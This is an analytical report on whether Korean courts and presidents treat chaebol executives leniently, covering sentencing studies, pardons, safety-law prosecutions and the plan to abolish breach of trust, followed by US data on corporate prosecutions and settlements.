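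The 50 other managers also worked for small listed companies, many of which are vulnerable to a manager who takes control, empties the accounts and leaves the shareholders with nothing. A judge might well send such a manager to prison while suspending the sentence of someone who moved money between two solvent affiliates. The 2018 sample included white-collar defendants from outside listed companies, and it started in 2000, when courts were still dealing with the aftermath of the 1997 crisis. Some chaebol defendants from those years may have run groups that had already failed, which would have given judges less reason to spare them.

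The definition of a large group explains little of the difference. Even if the 2016 sample contained only defendants from the ten largest groups, we would expect a gap of 11.2 points based on the 2018 results. The small sample probably contributed, but a 38-point gap based on 78 people has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to account for the rest. The 38-point figure probably overstates the difference in how courts treat similar offenders, and 10 points seems the better estimate.

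### Share prices and jobs

Choi and colleagues (2016) found that companies outside the large groups lost an average of a quarter of their market value when they first disclosed an accusation. Three-quarters of these companies' convicted managers eventually lost their posts. Companies in large groups showed neither effect.

The steady share prices don't prove that investors expected leniency. A theft of 50 billion won is 25% of the value of a company worth 200 billion, but only 0.25% of one worth 20 trillion. Investors could therefore have ignored the accusation at the larger company even if they expected its chairman to go to prison.

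Oxford Law's *Estimating the Value of Absolute Power* (2016), about a study of Korean rulings on controlling shareholders, starts from the expectation that prosecuting or sentencing an owner lowers the firm's value, because owners usually help to run their firms and would be absent for a time. If investors believed this, the steady share prices suggest that they thought prison unlikely. If they instead thought that the company could manage without its chairman, the courts had less reason to fear that a prison term would damage it. Neither possibility supports the argument that judges had to spare these owners for the sake of the economy.

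Whether convicted managers keep their jobs matters for deterrence because dismissal is also a punishment. A manager of a small listed company who considered embezzlement faced perhaps a 38% risk of prison after conviction and a 75% risk of losing the post. A manager from a large group faced little risk of either, partly because a family that controls the board is unlikely to remove one of its own members.

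Choi and colleagues suggest that this leniency gives managers another motive to build empires, since growth would also bring legal protection. Their argument depends on size itself causing the leniency. They found lower imprisonment for managers of large firms as well as for those in large groups, but a sample of 78 can't separate the effect of size from those of wealth, fame and family control.

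### Former judges for the defence

Rich defendants can hire better lawyers, and in Korea the most sought-after include judges who have just left the bench. In *Quantifying the Impact of the Revolving Door*, Choi examined 318 high-profile white-collar offenders and found that those represented by recently retired senior judges were about 15 percentage points more likely to receive a suspended sentence than those with ordinary lawyers.

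This figure combines the effects of skill and connections. A former senior judge knows how judges weigh evidence, and also knows the judges themselves, some of whom may be former subordinates. Choi separated the two effects using time since retirement. A lawyer who left the bench 18 months ago understands sentencing about as well as one who left six months ago, but has weaker ties to the court. If clients were paying for skill, the advantage should fade slowly or even grow with practice. Choi predicted that favours to former judges would shrink substantially after one year, and found a break at that point. The advantage also disappeared in cases that attracted media attention, which fits favours better than skill, because publicity should not make a good argument less persuasive.

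The method has a weakness because clients choose their lawyers. A newly retired judge may charge the highest fees in the first year and so attract the richest defendants, who can also afford to repay their victims before sentencing. If poorer clients come later, the lawyer's results will worsen even if judges show no favouritism. The media result has a similar problem, since reporters may choose to cover the worst crimes.

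Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Lawyers*, used a different method to separate skill from connections in China. They compared former judges' results in their home courts with their results elsewhere, because legal knowledge is useful in any court while friendships with local judges help only at home. In otherwise identical lawsuits, former judges won 8–23% more often than other lawyers, and the comparison of courts suggested that both skill and connections contributed. Chinese lawsuits are very different from Korean criminal sentencing, but the result makes it less likely that favours explain all of the Korean advantage.

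The media result matters most for the chaebol gap because the trial of a chaebol chairman always attracts the press. If a former judge's influence disappears under media attention, it can hardly explain why the country's most famous defendants receive suspended sentences. Choi, Kang and Lee also found that the chaebol gap remained after they controlled for the quality of legal representation. Expensive lawyers therefore explain leniency towards rich but obscure defendants better than they explain leniency towards chaebols.

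Judges could still favour a chaebol because they hope to work for it, a possible cause suggested in the 2016 study. Park reports in ProMarket that from 2013 to 2016, between 47 and 67 Korean judges a year left before the mandatory retirement age, while the courts appointed 83 to 111 new ones a year. Most of those who left were in their forties and fifties, and they typically joined chaebols' legal teams or law firms with chaebols as major clients. To find out whether the prospect of such jobs changes rulings, researchers would have to compare the sentences given by judges who later took them with those given by colleagues who stayed.

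### Weak cases and selective charges

Weaker evidence might explain why chaebol defendants receive lighter sentences. In the 2016 sample, 78 of the 84 indictments ended in conviction, so few cases were weak enough to end in acquittal. Weak evidence can still lead to a light sentence if the judge convicts on only some of the charges or accepts a smaller estimate of the loss. Park argues that courts are lenient even when the evidence is irrefutable, and that they typically cite the founding families' value to the economy. That claim rests on well-known trials, which can't show how often courts reason this way.

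Selection can bias the result in either direction. If prosecutors hesitate to charge chaebol executives and act only on the worst offences, the chaebol defendants in court have committed worse offences than the others, and the measured gap understates the leniency. If public anger after the 1997 crisis made prosecutors charge chaebol executives for conduct they would have overlooked at a small company, the measured gap overstates it. Choi, Kang and Lee tested for selection bias, and their main results held. Such tests usually need a variable that affects whether prosecutors bring charges but not the sentence, which is hard to find. The seriousness of the crime, for example, affects both.

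### "No private gain"

The best-supported rival explanation comes from the sentencing opinions. Choi, Kang and Lee found that judges often accepted the defence that the offender had gained nothing personally. Chaebol defendants argued that they had moved money between affiliates to help the whole group, for example by supporting a troubled subsidiary. Such transactions accounted for much of the sentencing gap between chaebol and other defendants.

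Judges have some reason to treat such cases as less serious than theft. But a family can gain from a transfer without any money reaching its bank account. For example, a family might own 40% of a failing company and have a 2.5% claim on the profits of a healthy one, which it controls through a chain of affiliates. If the chairman makes the healthy company give 100 billion won to the failing one, the family loses 2.5 billion won through the healthy company and gains up to 40 billion through the failing one, while the healthy company's other shareholders lose 97.5 billion. If the failing company has large debts, its lenders may take most of the money, but the family keeps control of a company it would otherwise have lost.

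If judges apply this defence consistently, part of the chaebol gap results from legal doctrine. Any owner of two companies could use the defence, but chaebol families use it more because they have more companies. The doctrine therefore favours business groups even when judges treat defendants equally. A judge who accepted the defence from a chaebol chairman but rejected it from the owner of two small factories would be biased. Comparing owners of small and large groups who made the same kind of transfer would show whether judges are biased in this way.

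Written opinions are also imperfect evidence of judges' motives. A judge who spared an important industrialist for economic reasons might cite "no private gain" because it seemed a more respectable justification.

### After the guidelines of 2009

Korea introduced sentencing guidelines in 2009 to limit judges' discretion and reduce disparities between defendants. The guidelines don't bind judges, but according to Chambers they work in practice because a judge who departs from them has to record the reasons. But Park writes that judges did not follow the new minimum sentences well in large embezzlement and breach-of-trust cases.

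The best data on the question come from *An Empirical Study on Impact of Korean Sentencing Guideline on Embezzlement Crime*, which covers 5,251 trial court sentences from 2009 to 2013. After the guidelines took effect, judges wrote more about the factors behind their decisions, but sentence lengths and the share of offenders sent to prison barely changed. Sentences were considerably heavier when judges applied the guidelines than when they didn't, even after controls for the sum involved. If the guidelines themselves had caused this difference, sentences overall would probably have become heavier after they took effect. Judges may instead have applied the guidelines in cases that would have drawn a heavy sentence anyway.

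The disparity between ranks also persisted. In guideline cases involving similar sums, judges imposed sentences of similar length on senior managers and self-employed offenders. Among those who went to prison, however, senior managers had shorter terms. The study doesn't separate chaebol managers from others, so it shows an advantage for senior managers at companies of all sizes.

*A comparison between individual factors and court organizational factors* analyses 2,110 embezzlement cases from courts in Korea's metropolitan cities between 2009 and 2012. The seriousness of the offence had the largest effect on the sentence. The defendant's criminal record and having a lawyer also mattered, but differences between courts were negligible. Any comparison by firm size therefore needs accurate controls for seriousness, because a modest error in measuring it could produce or hide a gap of 10 points.

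Nobody appears to have compared the sentences of chaebol defendants and others under the guidelines. The two published comparisons cover cases only up to 2008, and Hansoo Choi worked on both, as well as on the study of former judges. The comparisons are good evidence that Korean courts treated chaebol defendants more leniently in the 2000s, but they don't show whether the courts still do.

These sentencing statistics may soon become harder to update. Kim and Lee (2026) reported in *Lee Jae-myung administration to report special measures after abolishing breach of trust* that in August 2026 the Korean government planned to present parliament with a proposal to abolish the crime of breach of trust and replace it with special provisions on property offences. If parliament agrees, later sentences will cover a different set of offences, and a fall in the number of convicted chaebol executives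 could reflect the new law rather than a change in how judges treat them.

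## How Korea has treated the heads of its largest business groups

The sentencing studies cover only the court's judgment, but a Korean president can later cancel the rest of a sentence. The constitution requires parliament's consent for a general amnesty, which covers everyone guilty of a given offence, but not for a special pardon of named people. Sean Choi observes in *Korea Inc*, a comment for a Minnesota law journal, that Korean prosecutors have a long record of convicting top executives, whereas American prosecutors charged no senior executive over the 2008 financial crisis. Choi thinks pardons have made the Korean record meaningless. Presidents usually justify them by citing "economic revival," "job creation," and "investment stimulus."

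The table lists six convictions of four men who led Samsung, Hyundai Motor or SK. Time in custody includes detention before and during the trial.

| Chairman | Main offences | Final sentence | Time in custody | Pardon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Kun-hee, Samsung (1996) | Bribery | 2 years, suspended for 3 | None | 1997 |
| Lee Kun-hee (2008–09) | Tax evasion, breach of trust | 3 years, suspended for 5, and a fine of 110 billion won | None | December 2009 |
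| Chung Mong-koo, Hyundai Motor (2007–08) | Embezzlement, breach of trust | 3 years, suspended for 5 | About 2 months | August 2008 |
| Chey Tae-won, SK (2003–08) | Accounting fraud, breach of trust | 3 years, suspended for 5 | About 7 months | August 2008 |
| Chey Tae-won (2013–14) | Embezzlement | 4 years | About 31 months | August 2015 |
| Lee Jae-yong, Samsung (2017–21) | Bribery, embezzlement | 2½ years | About 18 months | August 2022 |

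The four men received sentences totaling 17½ years but spent a little under five years in custody, more than half of it during Chey's second prison term. Their cases show how leniency worked and what reasons officials gave for it, but because they are the most famous ones, they can't tell us how often Korean executives go to prison.

### Three years, suspended for five

Three of the six sentences are identical. Global Anticorruption Blog's *South Korea's Moment for Chaebol Reform is Now* calls this the "three-five" rule, under which a chaebol executive receives three years in prison, suspended for five, and later clemency cancels the rest. Three years is the longest prison term a court can suspend, and five years is the longest suspension, so this is the heaviest sentence that keeps the offender out of prison.

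Parliament tried to stop judges from suspending sentences for embezzlement or breach of trust involving five billion won or more by setting a minimum of five years in prison. But a judge who finds mitigating circumstances may halve that minimum to two and a half years, and can then choose a term short enough to suspend.

The blog also wrongly describes the three-five sentence as available only to chaebol executives. Judges can give it to any defendant, and in the 2016 study most convicted managers from outside the large groups also stayed out of prison. Chaebol defendants differ from others in how often judges suspend their sentences and in who receives a pardon afterwards.

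Lee Kun-hee, who chaired Samsung from 1987, benefited from both suspended sentences and presidential pardons. His first conviction was for bribing a former president, Roh Tae-woo. In 2008 a special prosecutor charged him with evading tax on shares held in other people's names, and with breach of trust over securities Samsung companies had sold cheaply to his children. The trial court convicted him only of tax evasion and sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for five. In 2009 the Supreme Court ordered judges to reconsider one of the securities deals, and the appeal court then found him guilty of breach of trust as well but did not change his sentence.

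Four months later, President Lee Myung-bak pardoned Lee Kun-hee and nobody else. The government wanted him to resume his work on the International Olympic Committee and help the Korean town of Pyeongchang win its bid to host the 2018 Winter Games, which it did in 2011. This reason concerned the chairman's usefulness to national prestige rather than workers or suppliers, as the national-champion explanation would predict.

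In February 2007 a court sentenced Hyundai Motor chairman Chung Mong-koo to three years in prison for embezzling about $100 million of company money, some of it to pay lobbyists. In September the appeal court suspended the sentence. The presiding judge, Lee Jae-hong, said he was unwilling to gamble with the national economy. The court instead ordered Chung to keep a promise to give away a trillion won of his own wealth, and to lecture and write articles on obeying the law.

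The Supreme Court rejected those conditions in April 2008 because Korean law defines community service as unpaid work for a number of hours, which excludes donations. The appeal court replaced them with 300 hours of service and kept the suspension. Ten weeks later, President Lee Myung-bak pardoned Chung and Chey Tae-won in the same Liberation Day amnesty, saying that it would help the economy. Lee had once run a construction company in the business group that Chung's father founded. This tie proves nothing about his motive, but both the capture explanation and the economic one predict the pardon.

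Judge Lee's reasoning depends on the idea that Hyundai Motor could not run well without its chairman, but the company kept making cars while Chung was in detention in 2006. The judge may still have worried about the long-term decisions that Korean groups leave to the head of the family, such as whether to build plants abroad.

### The chairmen who went to prison

Chey Tae-won's first conviction followed the usual pattern. In 2003 a court found that he had taken part in an accounting fraud of about 1.5 trillion won at SK Global, a trading company in the group, and sentenced him to three years. He left on bail after seven months, the appeal court suspended his term in 2005, and the 2008 amnesty erased it.

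In January 2013 another court sentenced SK chairman Chey Tae-won to four years in prison for taking some 45 billion won from SK companies to fund private bets on futures and options, and jailed him immediately. The appeal court and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence. He served 31 months before President Park Geun-hye pardoned him in August 2015, again to help the economy.

Unlike in 2005, Chey had an earlier conviction, which would count against any defendant, and the money had gone into his own speculation, so he could hardly argue that he had acted for the group. Public opinion had also turned against the chaebols. Both main candidates in the 2012 presidential election promised to curb them, and Park pledged to limit pardons for their leaders. The timing fits the idea that public anger makes a dominant firm's leader easier to punish, although Park's later pardon of Chey shows that this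 pressure can fade quickly. Kim Seung-youn, the chairman of the Hanwha group, also went to prison in 2012, but in 2014 judges replaced his sentence with a three-year term suspended for five years.

The case against Lee Jae-yong, Lee Kun-hee's son, had more reversals than any other. Prosecutors accused him of promising or paying bribes worth about $38 million to President Park and a close friend of hers. In August 2017 the trial court found that 8.9 billion won, about a fifth of that sum, counted as bribes, and sentenced him to five years in prison. In February 2018 the appeal court counted only 3.6 billion won, said he had given in to the president's demands, and reduced the sentence to two and a half years, suspended. He was released after almost a year in detention.

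The size of the bribes mattered because the money came from Samsung, so paying them was also embezzlement, and embezzling five billion won or more carries a minimum sentence of five years. The appeal court had counted only 3.6 billion. In August 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that it should also have counted three horses that Samsung bought for the friend's daughter and a payment to a winter sports foundation, which brought the total to 8.6 billion won. In January 2021 the appeal court again imposed two and a half years, this time without suspending the sentence. The judges considered whether to be lenient because Samsung had set up an outside committee to monitor its compliance with the law, but concluded that nobody could yet be sure the committee worked.

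Lee left prison on parole in August 2021, after serving 60% of his term. The justice minister cited the pandemic's effect on the economy. President Yoon Suk Yeol pardoned him a year later, after his term had ended, citing the need to overcome an economic crisis. The pardon freed Lee from a rule that bars people convicted of large economic crimes from working for related companies for five years, which was the part of the punishment that affected Samsung most directly.

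The economic reasons for releasing the chairmen are hard to check, but company profits during their absences provide a rough test. Samsung Electronics made a record operating profit in 2017, a year Lee spent mostly in detention. SK hynix set records in 2013 and 2014, while Chey was in prison. Rising memory chip prices explain much of this, and the effects of a delayed investment could take years to show up in profits. Still, the results do not support the fear that a large company falters as soon as its chairman goes to prison.

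### Acquittal is a different outcome

Lee Jae-yong's second trial concerned the $8 billion merger of two Samsung companies, Samsung C&T and Cheil Industries, in 2015. Lee owned a large stake in Cheil but no significant stake in Samsung C&T, which held a block of shares in Samsung Electronics, the group's most valuable company. A merger on terms that favoured Cheil would therefore increase his influence over Samsung Electronics at the expense of C&T's shareholders. Prosecutors charged him with manipulating share prices and with accounting fraud to secure such terms.

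The Seoul Central District Court acquitted him in February 2024. According to Associated Press' *South Korea's top court upholds acquittal of Samsung's Lee* (2025), the court ruled that prosecutors had not adequately proved that the merger was an unlawful scheme to strengthen his control. The judges also refused to consider much of the computer data behind the charges because investigators had seized it improperly. The appeal court upheld the acquittal in February 2025, and the Supreme Court did the same in July. Reuters' *South Korea's top court clears Samsung Chairman Lee* (2025) linked the ruling to Samsung's attempt to catch up in AI chips, but this was not a ground for the decision.

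Lee could be guilty of bribery to win government support for a merger and innocent of fraud in carrying it out, because the charges concern different acts. A person can bribe an official to support a lawful transaction, just as a builder can bribe an inspector to approve a sound house.

A suspended sentence or a pardon is lenient because it reduces the penalty after a court has found the defendant guilty. An acquittal for lack of proof involves no finding of guilt, but it could still reflect favouritism if judges demanded stronger evidence against a powerful defendant than against others. In Lee's case, favouritism would have had to influence three courts in turn, and the same judiciary had sent him to prison four years earlier.

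Acquittals may also reflect how eagerly prosecutors pursue famous defendants. *South Korea rethinks breach of trust, its most serious corporate crime* (Choi, 2025) reports that critics accuse prosecutors of overreach, particularly against conglomerates. The Korea Herald's *Appeals court upholds Kakao founder's acquittal on stock price manipulation charges* (2026) describes another failed prosecution, of Kim Beom-su, the founder of one of the country's largest internet companies. If prosecutors bring weaker cases against prominent executives, those executives will face more trials and be acquitted more often.

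### Punishing executives for deaths at work

Trials for bribery and embezzlement depend on what an owner personally did, but the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since 27 January 2022, makes the person at the top of a business responsible for how it manages safety. That person must provide staff and a budget for preventing accidents and take steps to stop them from recurring (KLRI, English translation, 2021). If a breach of these duties leads to a death, the person faces at least one year in prison or a fine of up to one billion won, and the company can be fined up to five billion won.

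That is about six minutes of Samsung Electronics' recent operating profit, so the Act deters the largest firms almost entirely through the threat of prison for executives.

Three years after the Act took effect, no court had yet applied it to a firm with 1,000 or more workers, according to a count by the Korea Employers Federation, a business lobby, reported in the Asia Business Daily. Of the 31 rulings up to January 2025, 27 concerned firms with 50 to 299 workers and four concerned firms with 300 to 999. Courts convicted in 29 cases and imposed an unsuspended prison term in only two. The federation used these figures to argue for loosening the law, and complained that punishment fell mostly on the heads of small workplaces with few resources.

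The absence of large firms from the 31 rulings is suggestive, but the sample is small. If large firms accounted for 9% of the cases that reached judgment, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of finding none among 31. Large firms can also afford long defences, so their cases may reach a verdict later. Prosecutors may be slower to charge them, or their plants may be safer. Distinguishing these explanations would require figures on deaths by firm size and on how many led to charges.

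The first accident under the Act led to a verdict only after four years. On 29 January 2022, two days after the Act took effect, a quarry face collapsed in Yangju, north of Seoul, and killed three workers of Sampyo Industrial, part of a building materials group. The trial opened in April 2024, and the verdict came in February 2026. The Asia Business Daily reported that the court acquitted the group's chairman, Jeong Do-won, because it could not find that he was the "responsible managing officer" whom the Act punishes. The court accepted that he attended briefings and sometimes gave instructions, but "given the size and organization of Sampyo Group", it could not be certain that he was in a position to carry out the Act's safety duties himself.

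Sampyo Industrial had its own chief executive, with a safety department and budget. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions*, prosecutors argued that Jeong had approved a dangerous way of digging to raise output, but the court found too little evidence and acquitted him. It also acquitted the chief executive, because nobody could show that he ordered or knew of the unsafe work. The court convicted four lower-ranking officials, gave them all suspended sentences, and fined the company 100 million won under an older safety law.

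The size of Jeong's group protected him here without any appeal to jobs or exports. In a group with many companies and layers of management, a chairman can influence decisions without formally making them, but a criminal court needs evidence linking the chairman to the specific failure. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions warned that companies would respond by spreading responsibility through their structure. A judge could answer that the alternative is to convict someone for holding a title. Parliament could settle this by defining the responsible person to include whoever controls the group.

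Prosecutors have appealed the Sampyo chairman's acquittal, so the reasoning about the group's size may not survive. The second trial is due to start in December 2026 (이데일리, *'중처법 1호 사고' 정도원 삼표 회장, 2심 내달 시작…1심 무죄*, 2026).

Aricell, a small maker of lithium batteries, is at the other end of the scale. A fire at its plant in Hwaseong killed 23 workers in June 2024. *Bereaved families protest Supreme Court's decision* (Lim, 2026) reports that 18 of them were foreign nationals. The trial court sentenced the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, to 15 years, the heaviest sentence under the Act. The appeal court cut this to four years in April 2026, and Xinhua's *S. Korean top court finalizes 4-year sentence for battery maker CEO* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court upheld the lower term on 20 October. The sentence of Park's son, who ran the plant's operations, fell from 15 years to seven.

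The appeal judges gave two reasons for reducing the sentences. Safety rules require an emergency exit in a building where people handle dangerous materials, but do not clearly require one on every floor, so the judges acquitted both men of failing to provide one on the second floor. They also gave credit for settlements with the victims' families (IANS, *Deadly plant fire*, 2026). Neither reason depended on Aricell's place in the economy, which was negligible. Strict reading of criminal statutes and credit for compensation reduce sentences for defendants of every size.

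Even so, four years matches the harshest sentence any of the four chairmen received, and Park has no large company to cite as a reason for a pardon.

Two other rulings from 2026 fall between Sampyo and Aricell. After a worker died in a machine at the SPL bakery in Pyeongtaek in 2022, the appeal court raised the company's fine from 100 million won to a record two billion, as 서울신문's *노동자 끼임 사망, 현장 책임 무겁다”…1심 1억→2심 ‘역대 최고 20억’* (2026) reports. It gave the former chief executive a two-year prison sentence, suspended for three years. In November, a court imposed the same sentence on the former head of the steelmaker SeAH Besteel, where five workers had died at one plant since the Act took effect, according to 김 (2026), in *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란*. Both companies belong to family-controlled groups, so courts have begun to convict chief executives within such groups under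 the Act, but they have not yet convicted the head of a group.

### The plan to abolish breach of trust

Breach of trust has been one of the main charges against chaebol chairmen. On 30 September 2025 the government and the ruling Democratic Party announced that they would remove it from the Criminal Act. The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling Party and Government to Abolish Breach of Trust Clause* (2025) describes the proposal as part of a wider effort to replace prison terms with fines and damages in 110 provisions of economic law. A narrower replacement law would cover serious abuses.

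Supporters of abolishing the crime of breach of trust object first to its wording. The statute punishes an "act in violation of duty" without defining it, so an executive may learn only from a Supreme Court ruling whether a decision was criminal. A district court judge quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Will the Breach of Trust Crime Be Abolished This Time?* said that courts had punished a fair number of people merely for failing to make the decision that proved better in hindsight. Fear of prosecution also affects companies' decisions. The head of a listed company told 비즈한국's *The Daejang-dong Trial and the 'Breach of Trust' Controversy* that the company had appealed a lawsuit it had mostly won only because its lawyers warned that accepting the small loss might count as breach of trust.

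They also argue that Korea is out of line with other countries. Germany, Japan and France have the offence but apply it more narrowly, while Britain and the United States rely on fraud and embezzlement laws and leave most disputes to civil courts. In Korea, the sole owner of a company can face charges for putting personal expenses on its card, although there is no other shareholder to harm.

The evidence that prosecutors overuse the breach of trust charge is less clear. Anyone can file a complaint, and there are more than 2,000 cases a year. Choi's 2025 article says that only about one in ten indictments ends in conviction, which is almost certainly a mistake. Daeryun (2025), a law firm, cites a Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry study that put the acquittal rate for breach of trust and embezzlement at 6.7%, compared with 3.2% for all crimes. Hansoo Choi's sample of listed companies gives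 nearly the same figure. The one-in-ten figure may be the share of complaints that end in conviction. If so, the burden falls mostly on people whom prosecutors investigate but never charge, and a rule to dismiss weak complaints early would help them more than abolishing the offence.

Opponents of abolishing the crime of breach of trust reply that the courts already protect managers who make honest mistakes. The Korea Corporate Governance Forum, an association of investors, lawyers and academics, points to the business judgment rule, under which judges acquit managers who decided in good faith. The Asia Business Daily's *Governance Forum Warns "Hasty Abolition of Breach of Trust Crime"* describes the forum's main concern, that civil law could not replace the criminal offence. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf, but few own enough shares to qualify, they pay the costs themselves,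 and they cannot make the company hand over its documents. The forum wants all three obstacles removed before the offence is abolished. A senior prosecutor warned that without the offence it would be hard to punish contracts that favour a controlling family. Such contracts are rarely embezzlement, because nobody takes the money directly.

Both sides could accept a law that keeps the crime for self-dealing and drops it for ordinary business losses. The choice between this law and full abolition matters most for business groups. Either would help the owner of a single firm who makes a bad investment. But an owner with several companies can move money between them, and would escape prosecution for doing so only if the crime were abolished without a strong replacement.

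Abolishing the breach-of-trust offence could also affect the president's own case. Prosecutors have charged Lee Jae-myung, who is not related to Samsung's Lees, with breach of trust over the Daejang-dong property development in Seongnam, where he was mayor. His trials have been on hold since he took office in June 2025 because the constitution protects a sitting president from prosecution except for insurrection or treason. According to Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Justice “Swift overhaul of the breach-of-trust offense”*, the court must close the trial without deciding on guilt if the offence is abolished, but prosecutors can amend the charge and continue if a replacement law still covers the alleged conduct.

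The opposition People Power Party says that this is the purpose of the reform. Jung Sung-ho, then justice minister, called the idea "like a story from a novel", and the president's office told reporters that linking the reform to one case distorted the facts (문, 2026, *靑 "배임죄 개편, 특정 정치적 목적에 결부하는 것은 왜곡"*). Business had demanded the change long before Lee's indictment, and a former head of the financial regulator, who had prosecuted such cases, also supported it. Whatever the motive, the change would benefit both the president and the chaebols. Parliament could remove the conflict of interest by keeping the old law in force for acts committed before the reform.

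Objections from lawyers and civic groups, and then local elections, delayed the plan until the ministry revived it in August 2026. With the president's approval rating in the 30s, the ruling party began to reconsider whether to abolish the offence at all, according to Financial News' *Ruling Party Turns Cautious on Abolishing Breach-of-Trust Charges* (2026). In September Kim Seung-won, then the nominee for justice minister, still called abolition the guiding principle, according to 이 and 홍's *김승원 "배임죄 폐지 원칙…특정인 재판 유리한 결과 위한 논의 아냐* (2026).

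In November, parliament created a special counsel to examine whether prosecutors under the previous government had fabricated cases, six of them against the president. Lawmakers removed a clause that would have let the counsel cancel charges (Yi 2026, *Special counsel bill deepens partisan rift over impact on Lee's suspended trials*). A new justice minister, Lee Yong-cheol, took office on 30 November and said that prosecutors would decide whether to drop the president's indictments (The Korea Times 2026, *New justice minister says prosecutors will decide whether to drop indictments*). Some business leaders could also avoid a verdict. 비즈한국 lists the heads of Hankook Tire and the Taekwang group among those whose trials or investigations could end if parliament repealed all the breach-of-trust laws, which would have much the same effect for them as a pardon.

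## United States data on corporate prosecutions and settlements

American prosecutors, unlike Korean ones, can settle a criminal case against a company without a conviction, so any favouritism toward large firms would appear mainly in which companies get a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) or a non-prosecution agreement (NPA). Two public records cover these cases, and both have important gaps.

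### What the two records count

The Corporate Prosecution Registry lists federal criminal cases against companies and other organisations, whether they ended in a guilty plea, a trial, a DPA, an NPA, a dismissal or a *declination* (a decision not to prosecute). Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Jon Ashley, a law librarian, started it at the University of Virginia after they struggled to find copies of a few agreements. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jon Ashley on the Corporate Prosecution Registry*, Ashley describes gathering cases from court dockets and news alerts. Guilty pleas take about six months to appear, according to Garrett (2017). The Registry had 3,485 entries in 2020 and has since passed 4,400. Ashley had no way to record each company's size.

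The U.S. Sentencing Commission, the agency that writes the federal sentencing guidelines, counts only organisations that a federal court has convicted and sentenced. It records how many people each one employs, but its data exclude deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) and non-prosecution agreements (NPAs). To compare outcomes for large and small firms, researchers therefore have to look up the size of the firms that signed these agreements.

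Some cases appear in neither record. Prosecutors often drop an investigation without announcing it, and defence lawyers advertise these "non-public declinations" on their websites as victories. There may also be secret agreements. In 2020 a Justice Department spokesman told Corporate Crime Reporter that all the Criminal Division's settlements were public. The office that oversees U.S. attorneys, the local federal prosecutors, said every settlement it knew of was public, but the spokesman had no information about the department's other litigating divisions. At the time, Ashley was trying to obtain 13 NPAs that the department had announced but not published. Corporate Crime Reporter's *After Years of Citizen Pressure, Justice Department Launches Corporate Crime Database* found only eleven entries in the department's own database when it opened. If large firms are better at ending a case quietly,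 the public records understate their advantage.

### Fewer prosecutions since 2000

Claypool (2025) added settlements to the Commission's figures in *Federal Data Shows Steep DOJ Enforcement Drop in Fiscal Year 2024*, written for Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for tougher enforcement. Convictions peaked at 304 in fiscal year 2000 and fell to 80 in fiscal year 2024, the lowest since the series began in 1994. The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so the terms in the table are approximate.

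| President's term | Fiscal years | Convictions | DPAs and NPAs | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, second | 1997–2000 | 1,001 | 6 | 1% |
| Bush, first | 2001–04 | 820 | 14 | 2% |
| Bush, second | 2005–08 | 800 | 102 | 11% |
| Obama, first | 2009–12 | 673 | 133 | 17% |
| Obama, second | 2013–16 | 647 | 182 | 22% |
| Trump, first | 2017–20 | 442 | 137 | 24% |
| Biden | 2021–24 | 382 | 74 | 16% |

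Convictions and settlements together fell from 306 in 2000 to 97 in 2024, so settlements did not simply replace convictions. Settlements peaked at 73 in 2015, when the Justice Department settled with dozens of Swiss banks that had helped Americans evade tax, and fell to 17 in 2024.

We can infer little about large firms from the decline in convictions. About 70% of the organisations that courts sentenced between 1992 and 2021 had fewer than 50 employees. If that share was similar in 2000, most of the decline came from prosecutors bringing fewer cases against small businesses.

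Courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal year 2025, up 38% from the year before, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*. The rise is poor evidence about the second Trump administration, because the fiscal year began more than three months before the president took office and sentencing often comes months after a guilty plea. Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September, and the Commission usually publishes its annual figures the following spring.

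The conviction count also does not reflect pardons. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned the company behind BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The company had pleaded guilty to breaking anti-money-laundering rules and been fined $100 million. Claypool believes it was the first presidential pardon of a corporation.

### Why counts for 2025 disagree

Law firms that defend companies publish their own counts, which appear sooner than the Commission's. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) counts 74 cases for 2025 that ended in a guilty plea, a DPA, an NPA or a public declination. Paul, Weiss counts 34 for the same year and kinds of outcome.

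Most of the 40-case gap between the two firms' counts comes from guilty pleas. Gibson Dunn found eight DPAs and six NPAs, while Paul, Weiss found three and five. That accounts for six of the missing cases and leaves 34 among pleas and declinations, and Paul, Weiss already includes five declinations. Gibson Dunn's list contains many tiny defendants, such as an Illinois duck-hunting club that paid a $5,500 fine for illegal baiting and a Missouri dealer in stolen catalytic converters. Paul, Weiss says only that it reviewed public records, so it may have left out cases that local prosecutors brought against small firms. U.S. attorneys' offices took part in 85% of the cases on Gibson Dunn's list.

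Paul, Weiss sees a slowdown in its count, while Gibson Dunn says that 2025 did not depart dramatically from earlier years, although its own total fell from 104 in 2024. JD Supra's *DOJ Fraud Section 2025 Year-in-Review* covers only the Justice Department's Fraud Section, which settled with 12 companies and indicted three.

The Commission's and Gibson Dunn's series even moved in opposite directions. The Commission's went from 113 in 2023 to 80 in 2024 and 110 in 2025, while Gibson Dunn's went from 83 to 104 to 74. Gibson Dunn counts a company when it signs an agreement and the Commission counts it when a judge sentences it, so a year with many pleas can raise the Commission's figure a year later. A one-year change in either series is therefore weak evidence of a change in policy.

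### Which firms settle

Guilty plea rates in the Registry differ widely by type of company. By 2020, 79% of all its cases had ended in guilty pleas, compared with 26% of its 174 foreign bribery cases, in which most defendants were large multinationals. AALS's *UVA Law Professor Launches Corporate Crime Database* reports that 89% of cases against private firms ended in pleas, as did 47% of those against publicly listed companies.

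Public Citizen's *Enforcement Uptick* reports that 10 of the 14 firms that settled in fiscal year 2023 had at least 5,000 employees. Of the 113 organisations that courts sentenced that year, about 76% had 50 employees or fewer and 12% had 1,000 or more.

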